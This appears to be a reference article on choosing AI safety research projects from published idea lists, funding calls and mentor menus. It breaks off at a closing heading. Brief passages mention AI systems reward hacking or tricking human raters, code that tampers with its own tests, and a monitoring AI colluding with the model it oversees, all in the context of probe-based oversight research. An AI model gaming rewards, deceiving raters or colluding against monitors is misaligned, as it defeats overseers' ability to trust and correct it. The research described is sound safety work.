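# Choosing AI Safety Research Projects from Published Idea Lists

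## What an idea list is and what research taste means

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Senior people in the field tend to have more project ideas than they can pursue, and some publish them. An idea list is a published set of research projects that its author would like others to carry out. Many newcomers take their first project from such a list instead of devising one.

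Idea lists come in three forms. An open list is free for anyone to use but comes with no money or supervision. Examples are *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden. In a call for proposals, a funder describes the work it wants to pay for and invites applications. An example is *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A mentor's menu is the set of projects a mentor offers to the people they will supervise. Mentors offer these in MATS, a months-long fellowship in which newcomers do AI safety research under an experienced researcher.

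Three technical terms come up on nearly all of these lists. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend them to. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity to understand how it works.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published an early idea list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sets out five problems: harmful side effects, systems that game their reward ("reward hacking"), supervision when human checks take a lot of time or money, safe exploration, and behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. They chose problems they thought researchers could start testing straight away, and proposed experiments for each.

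### Why people publish their ideas

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of interpretability projects in mid-2024 and explained why. Its interpretability team had just finished several projects and had to decide what to do next. The members wrote down many ideas and were excited about more of them than they could work on, so they shared the list. Having more ideas than time seems to be common. In *The Research Process*, the researcher shash42 recalls asking on social media how others cope with a growing stock of interesting ideas and no time to try them. The question had received 48 comments by the time *The Research Process* was posted.

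An idea on a list has met somebody's standard, but usually a looser one than its author uses to choose his or her own projects. Apollo's team, for example, had first pick of its own ideas and warned that not every member rated every project a high priority.

Someone new to a field does not know which ideas others have already tried, and because failed attempts often go unpublished, even a careful literature search will miss some of them. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, writes that a researcher has to know how a project fits into existing work, but also that deep knowledge of a literature takes time and comes more easily after some hands-on research. Choosing a good project therefore takes knowledge that people mostly get by doing projects. For the first project or two, Nanda suggests relying on a mentor and reading a few key papers. He says that someone else's research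 agenda can also be a source of problems, and an open list offers roughly that to people who have no mentor.

### The four stages of a project

Nanda divides research into four stages. In the first, ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. This can require a long search, or take a few minutes if a mentor provides one.

The next stage is exploration, where the aim is to learn more. The researcher runs many quick experiments and looks at the data from different angles, because most people do not yet know the right question to ask. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here. They believe they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have neither, although that is normal at this stage.

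The understanding stage begins once the researcher has a specific hypothesis and can say what evidence would count for or against it. One of Nanda's examples is the hypothesis that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the message. In the last stage, distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, makes a case for each that would persuade a sceptical outsider, and writes it up. Researchers move back and forth between the stages. They may return to exploration after an odd test result, and they often notice a missing experiment while writing up.

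An item on a list covers ideation at most, and even one of the better-specified items on Apollo's list leaves much of the work to be done. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher there, proposed trying to understand a toy language model completely, and suggested TinyStories, a family of very small models that write simple children's stories. Whoever took on the project would look in the model's weights for every simple rule that the model follows, write those rules as ordinary Python code, and compare the code's performance with the model's.

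Bushnaq's item is a few lines long. It doesn't say which model to use, how to search for rules, or what score would count as a good match, so the researcher must decide these before exploring. It also doesn't mention that nobody can predict which rules will turn up, or that a good score could be misleading. Children's stories are repetitive, so even if the code does nearly as well as the model, a program that only counted which words tend to follow which, without using the model's weights, might do nearly as well too. The researcher would have to build that simpler program and show that it does worse than the code before concluding anything about the model.

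Even ideation is only partly done when a reader opens a list. Apollo's list has dozens of items, and Apollo could not know a given reader's skills, time, or computing power. The reader still has to choose an item and turn it into a plan. For some items, planning is most of the early work. Nanda describes the hardest grade of problem on his list as only a rough idea, and Finnveden says that most of his projects need more thought before anyone could start.

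Nanda based his four stages on supervising more than 20 papers, nearly all in a field where an experiment can give an answer the same day, and he warns that the stages may not work for other people. They probably suit the projects on Finnveden's list less well. A project to draft norms for how governments should act during very fast technological change allows few quick experiments, so exploring means reading and talking to people, and it is harder to tell when a hypothesis has failed.

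### Research taste

All of this calls for research taste, the learned judgement of which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. The *Research Taste* page on the forum LessWrong defines it more narrowly, as the "intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry", which makes taste sound like a matter of choosing what to investigate.

Nanda's account is much broader. He describes taste as an intuitive understanding of what good research looks like, based on knowledge of the subject, familiarity with good and bad work, and a sense of which problems matter. Choosing a problem is the part people discuss most, but he treats it as one of several. During exploration, taste means noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look and which are noise. During understanding, it means designing experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true.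 During distillation, it means seeing which claims are both interesting and defensible, and what to leave out. A researcher must also judge when to give up on a direction, and Nanda suggests asking often whether the work is still yielding enough information for the time it takes.

The TinyStories project would call for most of these decisions. Suppose the Python code matches the model well except where a character's name returns after a long gap. The mismatch could come from a mechanism nobody has described or from a bug, and the researcher has to decide whether to investigate it, which might take two weeks. Or suppose each new rule improves the code's score by less than the one before. At some point the researcher should stop and write up what the rules explain, but choosing when takes judgment that textbooks don't cover.

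Nanda's definition of research taste is broad enough that people who take every problem from a list still exercise taste on most working days. If taste were only the ability to choose problems, they would get very little practice at it. They do miss practice at coming up with good problems. How much that matters depends on how far judgement about experiments carries over to judgement about problems, which the definition alone does not show.

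### Five questions for comparing lists

Lists differ a good deal in how much of this work they take off the reader's hands. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

1. For whom did the author write it?
2. How fully does it specify each item?
3. How does it rank the items?
4. What help comes with it?
5. Does anyone keep it up to date?

What goes on an idea list depends on its intended readers. Nanda wrote for people new to the field and picked problems he thought they could make progress on, so he left out many important ones that were less concrete. Open Philanthropy invited both experts and near-beginners, and said its choice favoured areas its grant evaluators already knew. Neither is a list of the most important problems in AI safety, so a problem's absence from either one doesn't mean it is unimportant.

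Items on the same list can differ widely in how much detail they give. One item on Apollo Research's list suggests in a single line that someone interpret Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models, with a technique called sparse dictionary learning. Another proposes applying the same technique to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and specifies the dimensions of the arrays the researcher would need. The AlexNet project is far easier to start, but it gives a newcomer less practice in planning, and two people who pick it independently are more likely to do the same work.

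Rankings measure different things that are easily confused. Difficulty grades help people judge whether they can do a project, and importance marks help them judge whether it deserves their time. Nanda gives both, using letters for difficulty and stars for the problems that excite him most. He calls the stars entirely subjective. Open Philanthropy's stars mark the areas it was keenest to fund, so they are useful to applicants but don't indicate difficulty. Apollo named the person who proposed each idea instead of grading its projects, which mainly helps readers who already know those people's work. In every case, a reader who takes an idea from the list is also relying partly on the author's taste.

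Help matters because a reader who has picked an item still has to do the exploring, testing and writing. Apollo and Finnveden both invited interested readers to get in touch, which can save someone from a bad start but doesn't commit either side to a second conversation. A grant can cover a salary and computing costs, and a MATS mentor normally meets a fellow every week. Help makes the most difference during exploration, when beginners are most likely to get stuck and an experienced person can often tell them within minutes that a line of work won't produce anything useful.

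Readers can easily overlook whether a list is kept up to date, and the history of sparse autoencoders shows why this is worth checking. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Nanda's 2022 list did not discuss the method, and by July 2024 he had added a notice that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, giving this gap as an example. Apollo's list, from about the same time as that notice, opened with many projects on sparse autoencoders and related methods. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking for ways of finding features that went beyond sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. A newcomer who picked up either open list a year or two late could have spent months on outdated questions. A call for proposals carries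 less of this risk because it has a closing date.

Broad problems last longer than specific projects. Reward hacking, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, was still on Open Philanthropy's list nine years later, as AI systems that trick their human raters into giving them high scores. But a problem can keep its name while the facts around it change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases and looked for what existing frameworks did not adequately address in them. Anyone starting from an old list has to do some of the same checking against real cases before writing a plan.

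## Open lists by Neel Nanda and Lukas Finnveden

Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022 as a series of blog posts, one for each of nine areas of the field, ranging from very small language models to image models and game-playing agents. Each post starts with his motivation (why the area matters and which problems in it excite him), then gives tips on method and common mistakes, then resources, and finally the problems. He thought that someone who read all the motivations but none of the problems would still get a good overview of the field. The resources include TransformerLens, a software library he wrote for running experiments on the inside of GPT-style models, so readers did not have to build their own tools first.

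Alongside the stars for exciting problems, Nanda grades each problem by difficulty:

- **A:** a good beginner's problem. Nanda guessed a few days to two weeks, after some preparation.
- **B:** within a beginner's reach, but a substantial project of several weeks or more. Partial progress should come much sooner.
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and easily a two- to three-month internship project. He advised people who were just starting out against these.
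- **D:** exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea that needs a lot of planning.

Nanda called the grades rough guesses, especially the time estimates, and gave a range such as B–C where a problem had an easy and a hard version. He thought being very excited about a problem was a great sign that a reader should try it. Anyone overwhelmed by the choice could take a paper they liked and read the post that built on it. He counted a project that flopped as a big win if the person learned a lot. Many projects that succeeded by that standard will have left no public record.

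### One problem, from entry to result

Problem 3.1, graded A, is one line long. The task is to interpret a model that sorts fixed-length lists, in the format START 4 6 2 9 MID 2 4 6 9. This requires training a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on many such sequences until it can produce the sorted half, then working out from its internals how it does so.

One public result came out of Alignment Jam (2023), a series of 48-hour research hackathons. Nanda spoke at the January event, and the organisers pointed entrants to his list and supplied starter code. Two self-described beginners, Bagiński and Kolly, submitted *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, one of the 15 submissions.

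Bagiński and Kolly used about the simplest transformer that could do the job, with a single layer containing only attention. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier items in a sequence, and each attention head sets how much weight each earlier item gets. Bagiński and Kolly found that their model attends to numbers in the unsorted half that are larger than the current one, and gives more weight to those closest in size. If the model has already written 2 and 4, and 6 and 9 remain, 6 gets more weight because it is closer to 4, so it comes next. The pattern was clearest in models with one head, while models with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

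Three people rated the project, which came third for mechanistic interpretability and thirteenth for relevance to machine learning safety. One judge praised the depth of the analysis and wanted to see it extended to large language models. The project seems a fair example of what a grade A problem can yield in a weekend, which is a clear answer to a small question with little direct bearing on safety.

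The question of what extra heads do stayed open until Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied it using a two-head model and lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The model learned to sort within roughly the first hundred training steps, when the two heads covered overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in training, the heads divided the numbers between them. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were closer together, one head instead ended up counteracting the other's copying, a behaviour researchers had already found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With more time and better measurements, a one-line beginner's problem led to a finding about how training data shapes a model's internal organisation.

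It is unclear how much Nanda's list contributed to the later paper. Urdshals and Urdshals took their model from Callum McDougall, who proposed and interpreted it in 2023 and found much the same algorithm as the two beginners. McDougall had also given Nanda feedback on the list. The list may have prompted his work, or sorting may just be an obvious task to try.

### How many problems people took up

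Jay Bailey, a reader of the list, made a public tracking sheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem or want to. The table gives this reference's own count of the first 98 problems, from a September 2025 copy of the sheet. "Circuits" are the parts of a model that together carry out one behaviour, and "superposition" is when a model represents more features in its internal activity than it has dimensions.

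| Category | Problems counted | With any entry |
|---|---|---|
| Very small language models | 23 | 1 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 11 |
| Models trained on algorithmic tasks | 33 | 13 |
| Superposition (first four problems only) | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 98 | 28 |

Twenty of the 28 problems with an entry link to some work, such as a paper, a code notebook or a student's write-up. The other eight only list somebody who was interested.

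Easier problems were much more likely to have an entry. Eleven of the 13 problems with a plain A have one, compared with two of the 21 graded C or harder and 15 of the 64 in between. The category of very small language models has no plain A, which is probably part of the reason it has almost no entries. Newcomers seem to have used the grades as Nanda intended. But short projects are also more likely to produce something to link to, so the sheet may exaggerate the preference for easy problems.

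Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a prediction market question, led to a count for the whole list. In July 2023, 12 problems had finished work listed. By 1 January 2025 the number was 29, and the question's author divided by 200 and settled on 14%. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a companion table to the sheet, numbers 339 problems, which lowers the share to about 9%. The 28 in 98 above therefore overstates progress, since it includes people who had only expressed interest and covers the categories that come first on the list.

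Both counts rest on voluntary entries and could be too high or too low. The row for the sorting problem links to Bagiński and Kolly's code but not to the 2025 paper on the same task. Elsewhere in the sheet, somebody has added a paper with the comment that it "may tackle" the problem, so a reader probably noticed the match afterwards. The list may not have influenced such papers at all. The sheet is decent evidence of which problems attracted newcomers, but weak evidence of how much research the list caused.

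### How the list aged

People kept using the list after July 2024, when Nanda withdrew his recommendation, saying it left out sparse autoencoders. Five entries in the counted part of the sheet have later dates, the last in May 2025. A Calvin University course page, apparently for spring 2025, still linked to the list, but the page had a warning that it had not been fully revised for that year.

By September 2025 Nanda had changed his mind about several kinds of project. He no longer recommended interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. He argued that the field already knew such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that deeper findings would carry over to real models because the toy ones are so artificial. He also thought that identifying a circuit in a language model was no longer enough, and that new work had to use the circuit to reveal something less obvious.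 He described small refinements and first demonstrations of sparse autoencoders as the tail end of a fad, though he still recommended using the autoencoders to explore a model when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

These revisions came from a change in Nanda's aims. The 2022 list treats reverse engineering as central to the field. By 2025 Nanda thought that completely reverse-engineering a model was close to hopeless, and he preferred work that makes partial understanding useful, for instance in detecting whether a model is lying. A list can therefore go out of date even if every problem on it is still unsolved. Of the 28 problems with entries in the tracking sheet, 24 are in algorithmic tasks or circuits, the two categories where his enthusiasm had dropped most.

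Those people didn't necessarily waste their time. Nanda told beginners not to worry about novelty or fads in their first throwaway projects, because the point of those is to learn. Others still use toy tasks this way. The Bau Lab's *Max of List* (April 2026) invited people to reverse-engineer two small transformers that find the largest number in a list, a task closely related to one of Nanda's grade A problems. The sorting problem is probably still a good exercise, but a researcher would now need a much better reason to base a paper on it.

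Nanda had hoped to write a second version of the list himself. The closest thing to one is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which has 29 authors, including Nanda, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. It shares a title with the companion table but is a separate work. The paper reviews the field and sets out problems it might benefit from prioritising, whereas Nanda wrote his 2022 list for newcomers. He recommends the review as a quick way to see what is out there, but warns readers not to defer to it too much, since its authors disagree with one another and wrote their own sections, often with strong opinions.

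### Finnveden's list

Lukas Finnveden's list, from January 2024, starts from a different question. He looked for projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, but that are not mainly about controlling AI or aligning it with human intentions. Most would be worth doing even if somebody could guarantee aligned AI, and a few matter most if misaligned AI is unavoidable. In the introduction to the series, Forethought sorts the projects into five categories, with one or two favourites in each:

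- **Governance during explosive technological growth:** norms or proposals for how states and AI labs should act when an intelligence explosion is possible. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and capabilities rise very fast.
- **Epistemics**, or helping people reach correct and well-considered beliefs: an organisation that starts using AI to investigate important questions, or legislation against harmful AI persuasion.
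- **Sentience and rights of digital minds:** taking existing ideas for what labs could do and adding enough detail to make them easy to carry out.
- **Backup plans for misaligned AI:** studying how training shapes the "personalities" of AI systems, to find traits that are easy to influence.
- **Cooperative AI**, which concerns bargaining and the avoidance of conflict: the same study of AI personalities.

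Finnveden labels projects with eight tags that let readers choose by skill: machine learning, empirical research, philosophical or conceptual work, surveys and interviews, advocacy, governance, writing, and forecasting. The tags help a philosopher skip the programming projects, but they don't show how long a project would take. Most projects come with only informal notes. Finnveden says that few of the ideas are his own and that he has surely missed earlier writing, so a reader's first job is to find out who else has worked on the question.

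Some items are much closer to a plan than others. The last article in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) explains the reasoning for studying AI personalities and suggests experiments. Even if researchers fail to make AI systems accept human correction, they might still influence a simpler trait, such as spite, the desire to frustrate others for its own sake. The article suggests training some models only on zero-sum games and others on games that also reward cooperation, then comparing how spiteful they become. Finnveden wants the tests to differ from the training situations, because a trait that appears only in familiar situations would be little use once people had lost control. He also suggests building on an earlier study that measured models' inclinations with large sets of generated questions. Someone who can train models could turn this into a first experiment fairly quickly.

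### Preparing one of the favourites

The project on norms needs far more preparation. The governance article in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) lists several candidate norms. One would make it a grave violation for a company or nation to start an intelligence explosion on its own, unless another had already begun or most other nations agreed. Another would cap technological and economic growth at perhaps five times its 2023 rate. A third would call a constitutional convention once AI reached a certain level, possibly with 1,000 participants drawn from nations in proportion to population. For each candidate, Finnveden wants somebody to fill in the detail, judge whether a credible norm could form around it and whether that norm would be good, check what happens if it gets only partial support, and finally advocate for it.

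A reader who picks the first candidate has to define the start of an intelligence explosion in terms an outsider could observe. The starting point is not obvious, because AI companies already use AI in their research. The reader also has to say whether "most other nations" means a majority of governments or of the world's people. The exception for nations that respond to another nation's explosion needs a rule about evidence, or any government could invoke it by accusing a rival. Partial support may be the hardest part, because if only half the capable nations comply, the norm could give the lead to the less scrupulous half.

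The growth cap looks more precise, but it also has gaps. Finnveden estimates that a world economy doubling in one year would be growing about 30 times as fast as it does now. By that estimate, a cap of five times the current rate would allow a doubling roughly every six years. Statisticians could check whether growth had stayed under the cap, but only after it happened. Technological progress has no comparable measure, and a dangerous invention might barely affect economic output.

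The reader must also decide what to produce and for whom. A philosophical paper on fair procedures, draft treaty language and a briefing for legislators would all fit the item, but they require different skills and contacts. A newcomer could start on these decisions without a laboratory.

### Objections and uptake

One objection to the whole list is that people could leave these problems to future AI systems. AI capable enough to cause explosive growth should also be able to draft better norms than a person working years earlier. Finnveden refers readers to an earlier memo of his for that debate, but the governance article in Forethought includes a relevant argument. A conflict between several parties often has more than one possible stable outcome, and the one they reach depends on what each expects the others to do. Someone who foresees the situation and proposes a way to handle it can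 change those expectations in advance.

That argument is weaker for projects whose value lies in having a reasonable answer early than for those whose value lies in having the best answer. A promise between governments is worth more if they make it before anyone knows who will be ahead, so work on it is harder to postpone. A theoretical question that doesn't affect anyone's expectations could more easily wait, provided that AI systems can be trusted with it and people have time to ask them.

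A second difficulty is that the work may not succeed in time. The first three candidate norms all depend on nations being able to verify that the others are slowing down too, and Finnveden calls how to do this "a big open problem". He suggests research on chips that cannot train AI and on mutual monitoring between rivals such as the United States and China. If nobody solves verification before growth takes off, a well-drafted norm might have little force. Finnveden thinks that even promises with doubtful enforcement would have some value. For example, if the US Congress passed a law full of promises to other nations, the country might be somewhat more likely to keep them. This seems plausible, but the benefit is much smaller than the one that makes the project attractive.

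Some projects could also do harm. One project is to make a public case for or against the view that explosive growth is likely and dangerous. Finnveden notes that a persuasive case might encourage people to race towards explosive growth, but on balance he would rather the world knew what was coming.

The number of people who have taken up his projects is unknown. The introduction offers comment threads on two forums but no tracking sheet like Bailey's, so a count like the one for Nanda's list isn't possible. Even a sheet would probably miss much of the work, because projects on norms or legislation can end in a private memo or a conversation with an official.

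## Lists that come with money or a mentor

Anyone can start a project from Nanda's or Finnveden's list right away, but applicants to a call for proposals first have to persuade a funder. Open Philanthropy published its *Request for Proposals* (2025), also headed *A Call for AI Safety Research*, in February and planned to spend about $40 million on it over five months, or more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover a researcher's bills for using commercial models, a single project of six months to two years, or a new organisation.

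The first application was 300 words long. Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks and then invite promising applicants to send a fuller plan with a timeline and budget. For a small grant, that plan and a short video call would usually be enough. People could send several ideas, and could apply even if they weren't sure they would take the money, because the call for applications was partly an experiment to gauge demand. Open Philanthropy told some applicants to revise and resubmit, and gave them three extra months.

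Open Philanthropy said experts could go straight to the areas they knew, but asked newcomers to start with the reasons for its call for proposals. It issued the call because it worried that AI agents near human level might develop goals that conflict with those of their users, and that today's safety techniques may stop working once AI is far more capable than people.

### Stars and daggers

The call covers 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and marked with a dagger those where it would set a high bar.

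| Group | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Half the stars are in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make an AI system keep to a rule and another looks for cases where it breaks the rule. Interpretability has the most areas but only one star, for applications of white-box techniques, which use a model's internals. Open Philanthropy knew of few cases in which interpretability had beaten black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, at a useful task. It therefore wanted projects that tried to do this and compared their results with those of the best available black-box method.

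Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a separate guide to the research areas (TAIS stands for technical AI safety), gives two reasons for the dagger on one area, the design of new, more transparent kinds of language model. Open Philanthropy thought the topic had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it admitted that its staff might not have the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The second reason is about the funder and has no bearing on whether an idea is good. A researcher with a strong idea for a new design might be right to pursue it and still do better with a funder who knows the subject.

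A beginner who treats every star as a suggested starting point could end up with one of the hardest areas on the list. For example, Open Philanthropy starred the estimation of rare misbehaviour, which means working out how likely a model is to do something so unusual that random testing would never catch it. The guide describes this area as a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

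### From a research area to a project

For most areas, the guide gives a description, required and preferred criteria for proposals, and example projects. Activation monitoring is one of the unmarked areas in the transparency group. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (its internal activity) to detect a property, such as whether the model is about to say something false.

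The usual alternative to probes is a monitor that reads the model's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy thought probes might do better when the monitor is weaker than the model, misses subtle faults, or is an AI that colludes with the model. Researchers had already used probes to detect falsehoods and code that tampers with its own tests, but as far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had yet shown that probes were useful for realistic oversight.

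That explains the main criterion, that applicants must compare their probes with a strong baseline. If they have plenty of labelled examples, the baseline should be the model itself, fine-tuned on those examples as a classifier. If they have few, it should be a model that is simply instructed to classify. A probe that does worse than the baseline can still be useful if the two together beat the baseline alone. The guide also says that the area covers monitoring and not steering (changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour), but two sentences later it says that steering is in scope, so one of these statements must be a mistake.

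One of Open Philanthropy's example projects is to collect several datasets that could each train a probe for the same bad action, train probes on a few of them, and test the probes on the rest. For lying, it suggests one dataset in which a model doubles down on false statements and another of deception games.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the games, and it catches nearly every lie there but does no better than chance on the other dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise something about the games, such as talk of opponents and moves, instead of dishonesty. Or the second dataset may just be harder. The baseline, a model with simple instructions, helps show which explanation is right. If it catches most of the lies that the probe missed, the problem is probably in the probe. If it fails too, the labels could be wrong, or the lies could be impossible to spot from the text, and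 the researcher will have to read through examples by hand. The TinyStories project on Apollo's list needed a similar check, but Apollo left the reader to think of one.

The applicant still has to choose a model, find or build the datasets, and decide what counts as a lie. The last is harder than it sounds, because a model that repeats a popular misconception has lied only if it internally represents the statement as false, which is what the probe is supposed to detect.

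Other examples in the guide are much more or much less specific. One concerns latent adversarial training, which searches for activations that trigger bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them. Current versions search within a small ball around known activations, and the guide suggests trying an ellipsoid that matches how real activations vary. In one example under activation monitoring, the guide says only that the field would benefit from rigorous benchmarks for probes.

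The guide also partly contradicts Nanda's later advice against interpreting toy models. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund people to reverse-engineer small networks. It argued that one fully understood network had led to a lot of further research and become a test bed for new techniques, and that researchers needed more such networks to avoid tailoring their methods to that one. But it wanted networks that had some connection to large language models and from which researchers would learn something new. A project like list sorting would be unlikely to meet that standard, so the two positions are closer in practice than they first appear.

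### Two other calls

Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems* required more work at the start. Applicants had until January 2022 to submit two to five pages on the steps they planned, what they hoped to learn, and how this would reduce the risk from AI. They could ask for up to $1 million over two years. The request covered four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Grantees had to report on their progress every six months.

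The longer form required applicants to plan before they knew whether the funder was interested. That is a lot of work for someone who will probably be turned down, although rejected applicants at least have a plan afterward. A 300-word application takes an afternoon, and applicants can leave most of the planning until they have some prospect of funding.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, has six subject areas:

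- technical AI governance, such as evaluating models or tracking computing power
- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

These are whole fields, so applicants had to bring their own project, though the call linked to a longer list of research they could extend or challenge. Finnveden's project on norms for an intelligence explosion would fit under international governance. To get it funded, an applicant would ideally have a particular audience in mind, know which questions the work would answer, and name some nearby questions it would leave out. Finnveden's list leaves much the same decisions to the reader.

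A newcomer would have had trouble getting that far. Coefficient Giving preferred research leaders who had a track record and worked at or with an established institution. It would consider people without a record if the project was especially promising and well defined, and said that named advisers could help. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it wanted other funders to make smaller ones. It also planned to give no feedback on most first applications, so rejected applicants usually wouldn't find out whether the problem was the idea, the plan or their lack of experience.

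### What the funder paid for and what changed

Open Philanthropy published a list of the successful proposals from its 2021–22 call. Those from the 2025 call are harder to trace. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's partner foundation, records a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, for work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. The money went through Redwood, which presumably had a say in what those researchers worked on.

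According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover all its grants in these areas, whether or not they came from a published list, so they don't show how much was awarded through the call.

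As spending grew, Coefficient Giving relied less on applications. When it closed the governance call, it said more of its staff would look for important gaps and try to fill them. It expected to open more governance calls but hadn't decided when. Another call, its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, closed on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to fund fewer projects than planned. It continued to evaluate the proposals it had received, but applicants had prepared them expecting more money to be available.

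The newest list is for founders. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. The project, launched around September 2026, also uses talent scouts and offers a bounty for referring successful founders. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three funding levels. The lowest provides $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months, and the highest goes past $200 million. Applicants can choose from the project's list of ideas or propose their own: "if you have a better idea, pitch it to us." Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong opinions about what to do.

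Project Tailwind is a poor substitute for the 2025 call for someone looking for a first project. Its smallest grant is four times as large as the 2025 call's, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission. It also automatically filters out any that its systems identify as written by AI. It recommends introductory programmes such as BlueDot Impact for newcomers. Experienced people can get money very quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. The money is for setting up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

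### Does money change what people choose?

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce impactful work. Some of them would have switched without a grant, and a published list makes it easy to overestimate the effect of the money, because applicants can redescribe a project without changing much of the work. The lie-detection project, for example, fits under activation monitoring, which has no star, but the starred area on applications of white-box techniques also includes designing probes that generalise better. Since both areas require strong baselines, an applicant could move the project to the starred one by rewriting a few paragraphs. If applications to starred areas went up, some of the increase would come from relabelling.

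There is also some evidence that offering money isn't enough. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders got no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. The governance call was still open at the time. One of his examples was technology for verifying international AI treaties, which had drawn too few good proposals even though it had been on Finnveden's list for almost two years.

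Muehlhauser was recruiting staff to search for founders, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. A lack of promising applications could also mean that very few people can build such technology, that those who can are paid more elsewhere, or that they never saw the call. Coefficient Giving seems to think people are the main constraint. In 2026 it wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encouraged the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries.

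The funder uses what Muehlhauser calls active grantmaking. Staff work out what project is needed, look for someone who could lead it, and try to persuade that person to take the money. They then reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views. This gives the funder much more influence over what gets done than a published list does, but it takes far more staff time.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, based on what they were working on two years later. If most of the rejected applicants had continued the same project, the grants probably sped up the work more than they changed its direction. If they had gone back to their old subjects, the money mattered much more. Coefficient Giving should have the application records needed to start this comparison.

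### A mentor's menu at MATS

A newcomer with a mentor can choose a project in conversation and revise it later. For example, Coefficient Giving's technical safety staff run a stream (a group of fellows and mentors) at MATS. Its fellows work as junior grantmakers, so it isn't typical of a research fellowship, but it shows how much a mentor can leave open. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page lists possible tasks and says that the choice between them depends on the team's needs and each fellow's strengths. Fellows agree on their projects with their mentor and have "a comparable amount of freedom as a new grantmaker" on the team.

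A fellow's tasks include investigating grants, assessing incoming proposals and interviewing experts about whether a possible project is important, neglected and tractable. A fellow might also write a section of a future call for proposals, which MATS says usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many people outside the organisation. The work is unusual for a newcomer because the fellow helps decide which problems other people will see on a list. It also gives practice at comparing problems.

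A mentor can help with a project in ways a written entry can't. A fellow who took on the lie-detection project could settle the definition of a lie with their research mentor in the first week, then change it with them when the first results came in. Someone with a grant but no mentor could make the same change, but would have to notice the need for it alone or find a colleague who did.

It is hard to judge from fellows' later work how much being given a project helped them. The mentors in the Coefficient Giving stream look for good judgement, clear communication and a technical background, such as relevant papers, earlier mentorship programmes or a job at a safety organisation, though the technical background matters a bit less for generalists. People like that would probably do better than average whoever chose their projects. To measure the effect of the choice, a programme would have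 to give some fellows a project, let similar fellows devise their own, and compare their later work.

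## Does working on other people's ideas build or stunt research taste?

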